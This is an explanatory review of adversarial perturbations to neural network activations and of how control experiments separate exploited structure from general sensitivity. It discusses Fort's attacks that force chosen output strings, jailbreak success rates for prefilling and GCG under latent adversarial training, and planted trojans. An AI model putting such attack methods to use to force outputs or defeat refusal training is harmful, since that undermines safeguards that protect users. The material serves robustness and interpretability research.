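# Showing That Adversarial Changes to a Network's Activations Exploit Structure and Not General Sensitivity

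## The question, and why beating random noise is not enough

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. An adversarial activation perturbation is a vector added to one of these lists and chosen to make the network fail. Researchers study such failures partly because they may show how a network represents and processes information. But the vector may have disrupted a specific part of the network's internal organisation, or the network may fail under any large enough change. Researchers need control experiments to tell which.

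Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, gives the example of a language model that predicts "species" as the next token (a word or a piece of one). Fort adds a vector to the numbers the model computes for the opening tokens, and the prediction changes to "friend", although the text and the model's weights stay the same. An optimiser finds the vector by adjusting it step by step, usually for 300 steps, to make the chosen wrong output more probable. The method works even when the chosen output is a random string of tokens.

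The numbers that Fort changed are activations. An activation is the vector that a network computes at a given layer and, in a language model, at a given token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running activation vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. The size of a perturbation, or its dose, is its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is often given as a fraction of the activation's norm. The effect can be a changed answer, a shift in the score of one possible output, or a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For next-token distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of P log(P/Q), and it is zero only when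 the two are identical.

### Rival explanations of a failure

The simplest explanation is the size of the added vector. Any network fails if the vector is large enough to drown out the original activations. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) added Gaussian noise to the hidden layers of image classifiers and proved that each noisy activation splits into a part that grows with the noise and does not depend on the image, and a part that stays within a fixed bound. Past some noise level, the growing part alone determines the prediction. Size could also explain Fort's attack, since the loss Fort minimised does not penalise the vector's length.

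A perturbation of modest length can still push an activation outside the range that ordinary inputs produce, so that later layers receive something unlike anything they saw in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods of editing activations often do this. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), moving activations along a straight line tended to take the model's predictions "off the data manifold", whereas following the curve along which real activations lie kept them closer to the intended result. A network can also respond to meaningless input with confident wrong answers, and often with the same one. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a classifier of handwritten digits, when fed pure Gaussian noise, gave some digit a probability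 above one half in 98.35 per cent of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent. About 45 per cent of these false detections were 5s and none were 8s.

Another possibility is that the network is fragile in every direction. The perturbation is small, but almost any vector of the same length would have caused the failure. This tendency of the output to change under any perturbation of a given size is called general sensitivity, and it varies between inputs and between networks. Ren and colleagues found that a typical photograph of a horse kept its label under hidden-layer noise that changed the label of an untypical one to "bird" or "airplane". Networks they had trained on a larger share of random labels changed their predictions under weaker noise, on average.

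The remaining explanation, and usually the one of interest, is structure, meaning a specific feature, direction or pathway in the network whose involvement predicts which perturbations work and what they cause. Candidates often come from steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to push a model's behaviour in a chosen way, such as towards honesty or towards refusing a request. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to gather examples that show the behaviour and examples that show its opposite, then subtract the mean activation of one group from that of the other. Two inputs that differ in one property form a contrast pair, and the difference between their activations gives a candidate direction for that property. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* cites an earlier measurement in which a vector built this way moved behaviour in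 the wrong direction on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. An "honesty vector" is named for how it was made, so the name does not establish what the vector does inside the model.

Candidates also come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature. But under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, feature directions must overlap, so a push along one also disturbs others. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that steering also moves activations away from the distribution the model learned in training, which harms fluency and general ability. A steering vector may therefore act both through a feature and through general disruption.

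*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a control handle from an internal variable, which helps clarify how much evidence a claim of structure needs. If adding more of a vector produces more refusal, the vector is a handle on refusal. Claiming that the model itself represents refusal along that vector and uses it to compute the answer also requires showing that the vector keeps working on different data, that its effects stay specific to refusal, and ideally that interventions on it combine with the rest of the computation in the expected way.

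### What any gradient gives for free

The most common control is a random vector of the same length. If the chosen vector causes the failure and the random one does not, general sensitivity to changes of that size is an unlikely explanation. But this result does not prove that the chosen vector exploits structure, as a short calculation shows.

Let f(h) be a single number that decides the outcome, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of its nearest competitor, and let the activation h have d entries. For a small perturbation δ,

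f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + g · δ,

where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which f changes with each entry of h. Among all perturbations of length r, the one along g raises f the most and the one against g lowers it the most. The change in either case has size r|g|.

Now replace the chosen vector with an isotropic random direction, one drawn uniformly from all directions. Write the perturbation as ru, where u has length 1. It changes f by r|g| cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and g. The squared entries of u add up to 1, and all axes are alike, so each squared entry averages 1/d. Turn the axes so that one of them lies along g, and the entry of u on that axis is cos θ. Hence cos²θ averages 1/d, and the typical change in f, taken as a root mean square, is

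r|g| / √d.

The plain average is zero, since u and −u are equally likely.

Many mid-sized language models have a residual stream with d = 4096, so a typical random vector has 1/√4096 = 1/64 of the effect of the gradient vector, or about 1.6 per cent. Drawing more random vectors helps very little. The cosine between a random vector and the gradient is nearly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/64, and the largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,000 random vectors therefore has about 3.2/64, or 5 per cent, of the maximum effect. A random vector with half the maximum effect would turn up less than once in 10²⁵⁰ draws.

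A random vector must typically be about 64 times as long as the gradient vector to move f by the same amount. Suppose the answer flips once f has fallen by a certain margin. Then there is a wide range of lengths at which the gradient vector flips the answer close to 100 per cent of the time, while random vectors of the same length almost never do. Any smooth function with a non-zero gradient would produce this seemingly decisive result.

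The gap can be even wider when the outcome is a KL divergence, because KL divergence grows with the square of the dose for small perturbations. If one direction accounts for nearly all of the model's sensitivity, the average effect of a random direction is 1/4096 of the maximum.

The same algebra covers an attacker who may search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The attacker can use only the part of g that lies inside the subspace, and its length is about |g|√(m/d). If m is 41, one per cent of 4096, the best vector in the subspace has a tenth of the full effect. Optimisation alone makes the best vector about √m times as effective as a typical random vector, which is more than six times here, even though the subspace was chosen without any information about the network.

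A gradient step can flip the predicted class even in an untrained network. This considerably weakens the argument that alignment with a trained network's gradient already counts as a discovery because training produced that gradient. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with random weights and inputs of length √d. With high probability, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1. The gradient also hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. One step of roughly constant length along the gradient therefore carries the output through zero and flips the predicted class, although the step is only about 1/√d as long as the input. For networks built from rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero, the proof also works with a single direction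 that does not depend on the input. So even a perturbation that works across many inputs, up to a choice of sign, does not require a learned feature.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for random convolutional networks. With probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step flips the output, and for most inputs the step's length is of order |x|/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible. Their proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) concludes that in many standard architectures, before any training, the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient grows as √d. All these theorems concern inputs, but a hidden activation is the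 input to the layers after it, so the same reasoning applies wherever those layers meet similar conditions.

A fifth explanation is an ordinary gradient. The chosen vector works because the output has to change fastest in some direction, and the optimiser found that direction. This isn't fragility in every direction, but it isn't structure yet either, because it doesn't let us predict which feature is involved or what else the vector will do. Comparing the chosen vector with a random vector of the same norm cannot rule this explanation out.

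### Noise comparisons in image classifiers

Researchers have compared adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that make a classifier err, with random noise since they first studied them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and searched for the smallest change to each image that would make a network mislabel it. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, for pixel values between 0 and 1, made the targeted network misclassify every image. Gaussian noise of the same size gave error rates of 2.2 to 2.6 per cent, barely above the rate of about 2 per cent on clean images. Even when noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was 51 per cent.

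An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so by the calculation above, random noise should need to be about 28 times larger than the best attack (the square root of 784) before it regularly changes the label. Noise about 16 times larger changed roughly half of the labels. A gradient alone would produce a gap of about this size.

A less famous comparison in the same work is more informative. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and tested the altered images made for one network on a network from the other half. When they scaled the alterations up to a standard deviation of 0.1, one set caused a 43 per cent error rate on the other network, compared with 2.7 per cent for noise of the same size. The optimiser never used the second network's gradient, so the difference can't be explained by the advantage any attack has on the network it was made for.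 Two networks with independent random weights would have nearly unrelated gradients, so these two evidently became vulnerable in some of the same directions by learning the same task.

Szegedy and colleagues also used random directions for a different purpose. Earlier work had concluded that single hidden units represent meaningful features, because the images that activated a unit most shared some visible property. They found that the images scoring highest along a random direction in activation space shared visible properties just as clearly, which removed the reason for treating individual units as special.

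Goodfellow and colleagues gave a linear explanation of why small changes add up. If a weight vector has n entries of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the weighted sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Zero-mean random noise, by contrast, has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector. They found a matching difference in training. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of adversarial digits, and training on adversarial examples cut that error rate to 17.9 per cent. When they instead trained with a random +ε or −ε on each pixel, a perturbation of the same length as the attack, the error rate was still 86.2 per cent. They concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the specific point it reaches.

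Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned these observations into a quantitative law. Let r* be the shortest perturbation that changes a classifier's label for a given image, and let d be the number of input dimensions. They proved that, for a linear classifier, a perturbation in a random direction must have a length of order √d |r*| to change the label, and that the shortest one within a random m-dimensional subspace has a length of about √(d/m) |r*|. The law extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two classes curves only slightly. To test it, they measured |r*| and the subspace length for 1,000 images on each of four image classifiers, then divided the ratio of the subspace length to |r*| by √(d/m), so that a perfect prediction would give 1. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces ranging from a quarter of the full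 dimension down to a hundredth.

For the ImageNet photographs in that study, √d is about 400, which explains how a classifier can withstand visible static and still fail under an imperceptible change. The middle case matters more for interpreting activation experiments. Fawzi and colleagues built one subspace from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and found in it an imperceptible perturbation that changed an image's label. The words are legible when the perturbation is magnified. They are there because the attackers chose to search that subspace, not because of how the network recognises objects. The same caution applies to an activation attack built from directions with human-readable names.

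*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are significantly more nonlinear along the direction of Goodfellow and colleagues' attack than along random directions through an input. The formula r|g| is therefore an approximation, and a linear model does not fully explain adversarial examples. Random noise is still a weak control, though, because the law that Fawzi and colleagues proved requires only a nearly flat class boundary, which is a weaker condition than a linear network, and their measurements agree with it closely.

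The effect of dimension also persists with newer architectures and defences. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 classifiers on the same kinds of images at four resolutions. They found that the average squared change per pixel needed for a successful attack tended to fall as resolution rose. They leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry combined with the distribution of real images, or the design of the networks.

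### What to ask of a control

Experimenters can often use a harder baseline than random noise. The control vector can be a random direction matched to the covariance of real activations, a vector from an unrelated contrast pair, or a vector optimised for equally long towards a different objective. Each control removes a different advantage that the tested vector might have had. For any experiment, it is useful to ask what the experimenters matched between the tested vector and its control, which rival explanations this ruled out, and which it left open.

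In a single study, Szegedy and colleagues made two comparisons that ruled out different explanations. In the first, they tested the network under attack with noise of the same size as the adversarial alteration. This ruled out size alone and general sensitivity to changes of that size, but an ordinary gradient could still explain the errors. In the second, they matched size again but tested a network trained on the other half of the images, against which the alteration had not been optimised. A gradient peculiar to one network could not explain the errors there. The remaining explanation was some weakness that both networks had acquired in training, which the experiment did not identify.

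## Forcing chosen outputs: targeted, untargeted and random perturbations compared

Targeted attacks on language models have a generic explanation, even though they look like better evidence of structure than untargeted attacks. A targeted attack produces a particular string the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack accepts any error. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) carried out a targeted attack by changing the activation of the first token in the prompt "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =", and the model continued with 40 tokens of verse. Noise can cause an error, but nobody would expect it to produce a poem. Random vectors are therefore a poor way to test the generic explanation for such precise control.

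### How much output an attacker can force

The attacker chooses a random string of tokens as the prompt and another, t tokens long, as the target. The model's embedding layer turns each prompt token into an activation with d entries. The attacker adds an adjustable vector to the activation of each of the first a tokens and runs the remaining layers as usual. To compute the loss, Fort feeds in the prompt followed by the target. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over the t target positions. The optimiser repeatedly adjusts the added vectors to lower this loss. The final score is the share of target tokens that the model ranks first.

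Fort repeated the procedure for targets of one token up to more than 1,000 and recorded t_max, the target length at which the score falls to 50 per cent. This length grew roughly in proportion to the number of tokens under the attacker's control:

t_max = κa.

The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens an attacker can force for each token whose activation they control. In the open model Pythia-1.4B, an attacker who controlled 1, 2, 4 or 8 tokens could force a maximum (t_max) of about 124, 262, 510 or 910 output tokens, respectively.

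Fort also weakened the attacker by allowing changes to only a random fraction f of the entries, and by requiring a single perturbation to force n different targets after n different prompts. The law became t_max = κfa/n, and twelve combinations of a, f and n on Pythia-1.4B all fell close to it. A perturbation that had to work on eight prompts forced about 17 tokens after each prompt.

To compare models, Fort converted κ into bits. An activation with d entries, stored at p bits each, gives the attacker dp bits to set. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits. The attack resistance χ is the number of input bits that the attacker must control for each output bit:

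χ = dp / (κ log₂V).

For the smallest Pythia model, d is 512 and p is 16, so one activation holds 8,192 bits. Changing it can force 24.2 tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits in total, so the ratio χ is 21.7. Since p and log₂V are both close to 16 in all of these models, χ is close to d/κ, the number of activation entries per forced token.

| Model | Parameters | Entries per activation (d) | Tokens forced per token controlled (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
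|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Fort describes the resistance as remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25 bits. That fits the Pythia family, but Phi-1's resistance is twice the top of that range.

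An attacked activation can also control tokens much later in the text. In the smallest Pythia model, κ did not fall when Fort placed up to 100 random tokens between the attacked activation and the target. With 2,000 tokens in between, attacking one activation could still force about eight tokens.

### Why random vectors cannot test this result

Fort reports no runs with random vectors, but they would have added very little, because Fort drew each target uniformly at random from all strings of its length. Any ten-token string that a random vector produced would have a 1/V¹⁰ chance of matching the target, where V is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, that is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Fort's scoring gives credit for each correct token, but the average score would still be only 1/V, or 0.002 per cent, with a random vector or with no perturbation at all.

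These figures follow from how Fort chose the targets, and they hold for any network. A model with rich internal structure, an untrained model and a model whose output changes under the smallest perturbation would all score 0.002 per cent with random vectors, so the comparison cannot show which kind of model was tested. Random vectors would be more useful for measuring how often a vector of the same length changes the output at all, which would show whether the model tolerates changes of this size.

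### Counting dimensions

Fort explains the result by comparing the size of the space the attacker controls with the size of the output space. The space of activations can be divided into regions, one for each string the model can output. Fort argues that if there are few possible outputs relative to the number of dimensions, regions for all the different outputs commonly border one another, so an attacker can easily move from one to another. As the number of possible outputs grows, this stops being true, and the attacker can no longer reach some targets.

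The proportionality between t_max and a resembles curve fitting. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten points with different horizontal positions, and doubling the coefficients doubles the number of points. The target tokens the attacker has to produce are like the points, and the activation entries the attacker can adjust are like the coefficients. In Fort's models, the attacker needs about 15 to 48 entries per target token, whereas a polynomial needs one coefficient per point.

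Fort tested the explanation by giving the attacker a much smaller space. In the smallest Pythia model, the attacker could only replace prompt tokens with other tokens, which provides 15.6 bits per position, compared with 8,192 for an activation. Dimension counting predicts that κ should fall by a factor of about 500. Fort searched greedily, trying every token in the vocabulary at one position after another, and κ fell by a factor of about 200. The attacker needed to replace roughly eight tokens to force one output token. The prediction is good considering how different the two attacks are. Fort attributes the remaining difference to training, when the model received only tokens and not arbitrary vectors.

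This explanation relies on the number of dimensions, the numerical precision and the vocabulary size, and not on what any direction in the network represents. It cannot predict which vector will force a given string or what else that vector will do. Precise control over the output is therefore possible even without the kind of structure at issue here.

Dimension counting does not explain all of the variation between models. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B all have 2,048 entries per activation and nearly identical vocabularies, yet one controlled token forces 43, 78 and 128 output tokens respectively. If χ were the same for every model, these numbers would be almost equal. Fort's formula accommodates the difference by giving each model its own χ, but χ is calculated from the same measurements, so it describes the difference without explaining it. Something in the models' training or design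 makes Pythia-1.4B about three times easier to control than Phi-1, and these experiments do not identify it.

The experiments also measure whether an output can be reached, but not how close it is. They put no penalty on the perturbation's length, and in one published example a single entry changes by more than 8. The idea of neighbouring regions concerns short distances, so a direct test would have to measure the shortest perturbation that forces each target.

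### What an untargeted attack adds

An untargeted attack is a better control for a targeted attack than a random vector is, because it is also optimised. Both attacks can use the gradient, run for the same number of steps and keep the perturbation within the same maximum length, so the only difference is the goal. Comparing them shows how much harder it is to cause a chosen error than to cause any error.

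In any network, targeted and untargeted attacks will need perturbations of different lengths. For each wrong class k, let m_k be the margin by which the current label outscores k, and let g_k be the gradient of that margin. In the linear approximation, reaching class k takes a perturbation of length at least m_k/|g_k|. An untargeted attacker can aim for the nearest class, while a targeted attacker must reach one fixed class, which is usually further away. The existence of a gap is therefore uninformative, but its size and how it varies between targets may be informative.

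Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues looked for the smallest change to each image that made their classifiers give any wrong label, and the smallest that made them give a chosen one. They compared the mean squared changes per pixel at which 90 per cent of attacks succeeded, using the most robust classifier at each image size. With photographs of 30 kinds of food, the targeted attack needed 3.56 times the untargeted distortion at 64 × 64 pixels and 2.63 times at 400 × 400. With 15 kinds of vegetable seeds, the ratio fell from 3.82 to 2.25. These are ratios of squared lengths, so the targeted perturbations for the seeds were about twice as long as the untargeted ones in small images and 1.5 times as long in large ones.

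The ratio did not follow this pattern in the third dataset, where classifiers had to identify which of ten image generators had made a picture. It fell from 3.46 to 2.27, then rose to 3.90. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that ratios become unreliable when both distortions are tiny. A change of classifier could also be responsible, because the most robust architecture for this task changed between 128 and 256 pixels and again at 400. The food photographs give the clearest evidence that choosing a target requires relatively less extra distortion as images grow, because one architecture was the most robust at all four sizes and the ratio fell at every step. The absolute gap between the two distortions shrank in all three datasets.

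They also proved a theorem that predicts the shrinkage. In a high-dimensional cube, nearly every point lies close to any region that fills a fixed share of the volume. Reaching a target class that fills at least a share V₀ requires a perturbation only about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) longer than reaching a region that fills half of the cube. For 15 classes of equal volume, this extra length is 0.93, whatever the number of pixels. For a fixed squared change per pixel, the total length grows as the square root of the number of pixels, so the extra length becomes negligible by comparison.

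The theorem assumes that each class spreads fairly evenly through the cube, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a share of the volume that shrinks at least exponentially with dimension. With realistic numbers, a closely related bound for untargeted attacks puts the probability above a negative number, which is true of any probability. The theorem also requires a fixed number of classes, whereas the number of possible strings in Fort's targets grows exponentially with t. The theorem is best treated as a plausible reason for the trend, not as an explanation of the measurements.

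An attack's success in forcing a chosen label is weak evidence that it used features specific to that label. In these classifiers, forcing a chosen label typically requires a perturbation less than twice as long as an untargeted one. Differences between targets are more promising as evidence. For seeds at 64 × 64 pixels, the hardest target needed 6.25 times the untargeted distortion, compared with 3.82 times on average. An account of the network's features that predicted which targets are hard would go beyond what dimension counting provides.

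### Random tokens in the same positions

Random controls are much more informative when the random change is realistic. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, ran an untargeted attack on the input text of six small language models (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5). They randomly chose a fixed percentage of token positions in passages from Wikipedia. At each position, they used the gradient to estimate which 50 replacement tokens would raise the model's loss most, tried all 50, and kept the one that raised it most, if any did. For each replacement they kept, they made a control by putting a uniformly random token in the same position.

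The loss is the same average as in Fort's attack, taken here over the tokens of the passage. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 on clean text.

| Share of positions attacked | Adversarial tokens | Random tokens | Part of the increase that random tokens reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.38 | 4.81 | 61% |
| 30% | 11.03 | 8.52 | 65% |

Adversarial tokens did more damage than random ones in all six models and at both rates. Chan and colleagues also compared hidden activations in the smallest GPT-2 at the 30 per cent rate, and the adversarial tokens moved them further from their clean values than the random ones did. Each pair of edits shares a position, so the number and location of the edits cannot explain the difference, and the choice of token must matter.

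Still, random tokens produce more than 60 per cent of the attack's increase in loss. Comparing the attack only with clean text would credit the optimiser with an effect that comes mostly from putting wrong words into a passage. Random directions in a d-dimensional activation space are much weaker, typically having 1/√d of the gradient's effect on a smooth output. A random token differs from a small push in an arbitrary direction because it is a word or part of one that the model has learned to process, and it makes no sense in context.

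The remaining difference may not reflect a specific weakness in the model. Chan and colleagues varied the length of the shortlist at the 30 per cent rate. When the attack tried only the gradient's first choice, the loss reached 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens, although this weaker attack may have made fewer replacements. With 100 candidates, the loss reached 11.65. Much of the attack's advantage seems to come from trying many tokens and keeping the most harmful. A control that tried 50 random tokens at each position and kept the most harmful would match this search effort and show how much the gradient contributes. The pairs are also not matched for how far each replacement moves the token's embedding, which could explain part of the difference.

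### Training against activation attacks

Earlier researchers used optimised activation perturbations to make models more robust, and their experiments included some of the same controls. Latent adversarial training alternates between two steps. The first searches for a perturbation of a hidden layer, within a length limit, that makes the model do badly. The second updates the weights so that the model does well despite the perturbation. Researchers hope that perturbing hidden layers will trigger failures that no one has found an input for.

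In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used untargeted perturbations, chosen only to raise the training loss. They clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch, to reduce the risk of making them meaningless. They first planted trojans in the models, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, and then continued training on clean data. One set of models trained with optimised activation perturbations, another with attacks on the inputs or word embeddings, and a third with random activation perturbations of the same norm as the optimised ones.

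In image classification, models trained with optimised perturbations achieved all of the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and robustness, whether to 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack or to the trojans. On the task of classifying text that describes injuries, optimised perturbations beat random noise only among the models that balanced accuracy and robustness most evenly. In Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model, all three methods, including random noise, sometimes made the planted trojans harder to remove.

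The image result shows that perturbations of the same length do not all train the model equally well. It agrees with the much older finding of Goodfellow and colleagues that training on random pixel changes gives almost no protection against adversarial ones. But random noise disrupts the model less than an optimised perturbation of the same length, so the models trained on noise faced an easier task. Casper and colleagues ran each method with several norms, which reduces this problem. A stricter control would lengthen the noise until it raised the loss by as much as the optimised perturbation does.

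In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted attack. Given a harmful request, the attacker perturbed four layers of the model to make a specific harmful answer more probable and a refusal less probable. They trained the model to refuse despite these perturbations, then tested it with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time against the original Llama-3-8B, 13.5 per cent after ordinary refusal training and 6.8 per cent after the full method. GCG, which searches for adversarial suffixes, succeeded 19.7, 3.9 and 0.9 per cent of the time against the same three models. The full method also included adversarial training on the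 word embeddings, so the hidden-layer attacks alone do not account for its improvement over ordinary refusal training.

The jailbreak experiments did not test random noise, but they included an untargeted attacker that only tried to prevent a refusal and had no harmful answer to aim for. Training against this attacker worked as well as targeted training, or slightly worse, against most jailbreaks, and it did less harm to the model's general performance. It worked much worse against prefilling and GCG. Most of the protection therefore did not depend on giving the attacker a harmful answer to aim for. Prefilling and GCG both try to get the model to start a compliant answer, which may be why training against perturbations with the same aim helped. The untargeted attacker still worked against one behaviour, refusal, so this comparison cannot show what training against general disruption would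 have achieved.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines the trained models' internals and concludes that latent adversarial training improves how they represent refusal. This is a claim about structure as well as how often attacks succeed. Supporting it requires a comparison with models trained on equally disruptive noise, because any training that makes refusal more reliable might also change its representation.

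## Attacks predicted from overlapping features in image classifiers

Counting dimensions can explain why an attacker has so much control over a network's output, but it cannot predict which perturbation will work. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the perturbation before running the attack, based on how features overlap in classifiers' activations. The attacks themselves changed the classifiers' inputs. In superposition, evidence for one feature also counts as weak evidence for or against others, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects to change the answer.

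They tested this idea at a classifier's last layer, where the features are known. The score of class c is the dot product of the activation h with a class vector w_c, which can be read directly from the weights.

### Deriving the attack

The simplest network in the study is linear. Its input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. An encoder matrix E compresses the input x into an activation h = Ex with m entries, where m is smaller than k, and the network then scores each class using that class's vector. The trained networks label more than 95 per cent of inputs correctly. Since the labelling rule is exact, Stevinson and colleagues could recompute the true label after each perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the true label did not.

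Suppose the attacker wants to move an input from a source class s to a target class t. Adding δ to the input moves the activation by Eδ, so the target's lead over the source changes by

(w_t − w_s) · Eδ = [Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)] · δ.

For a δ of fixed length, this dot product is largest when δ points the same way as the vector in square brackets. The best perturbation is therefore

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Each entry of δ is the dot product of w_t − w_s with the column of E that maps that input into the bottleneck. In the trained networks, the evidence for class c enters the bottleneck along almost the same direction as w_c, the vector the network uses to read it out. The attack should therefore change the evidence for class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s), even if c is neither the source nor the target. If w_c is perpendicular to both w_s and w_t, the evidence for class c should not change.

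A small example shows how this produces an error. Take three classes with one input each and a bottleneck of two dimensions, with class vectors that Stevinson and colleagues use in an illustration:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (1, −1)/√2.

The input (0.4, 0.6, 0) gives the activation (0.4, 0.6) and the scores 0.4, 0.6 and −0.14, so the network correctly answers class 2. To make it answer class 1, the attacker computes w₁ − w₂ = (1, −1), whose dot products with the three class vectors are 1, −1 and √2. A perturbation of length 0.12 in these proportions is (0.06, −0.06, 0.085), which changes the input to (0.46, 0.54, 0.085). Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the third component of the input adds another (0.06, −0.06) to the activation. The activation is now (0.52, 0.48), so the network answers class 1.

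The attack changes the evidence for class 3 the most, even though class 3 is not involved in the mistake. If the three class vectors were at right angles, which would require a third dimension, the attack would not change the evidence for class 3, and the network would rank class 1 above class 2 only when class 1 really had more evidence. The arrangement of the vectors matters as well as the number of dimensions. If w₃ were (1, 1)/√2, it would lie in the same plane, but its dot product with w₁ − w₂ would be zero, so the attack would again leave the evidence for class 3 unchanged.

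### Tests on the small networks

Stevinson and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient and pulls the perturbation back within a length limit. They measured the cosine similarity between the perturbations PGD found and the predicted ones. It was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was 0.00 in all three cases.

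The random baseline is weak. The vector Eᵀ(w_t − w_s) is the gradient of the target's lead over the source, and in a linear network this gradient is the same at every input. PGD follows gradients, so it should find roughly this direction whether or not the features overlap, and random directions would give the same 0.00 in a network with no overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the formula does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. A fairer control would keep only the random directions that change the network's answer from the source to the target. These must raise the target's lead, so their cosine with the prediction is always positive.

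In more informative experiments, Stevinson and colleagues changed the amount of overlap by varying the number of classes per dimension, and measured the percentage of inputs that the network still labelled correctly under attack.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
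| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Crowding has a large effect at a fixed width, so a narrow layer alone cannot explain the errors. The number of classes alone cannot explain them either, because networks with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2 per cent accuracy, while those with six classes in two dimensions kept 31.0 per cent.

With as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned orthogonal class vectors, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. This partly follows from how the task defines success, because without overlap the network can compute the labelling rule exactly, and a network that is always right has no adversarial examples. The result shows that compression causes the errors in this task, but it can't show that removing overlap would protect a network that has learned an imperfect rule. Shi and colleagues add that this control changes the layer's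 width relative to the number of classes. It does not test an orthogonal arrangement in a layer still too narrow for its features.

In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues kept the layer narrow but forced one class vector to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. This result follows from the formula, but the experiment confirms that attacks use their limited length on the features that overlap.

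### Whether attacks transfer

Like Szegedy and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues tested attacks made for one network on another. They trained networks on three kinds of data and compared 45 pairs of networks for each. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their class vectors differently in each training run, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the classes were active in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33 per cent transferred. When all the classes were linked in a circle, so that neighbours tended to be active together, the arrangements were nearly the same and 98 per cent transferred.

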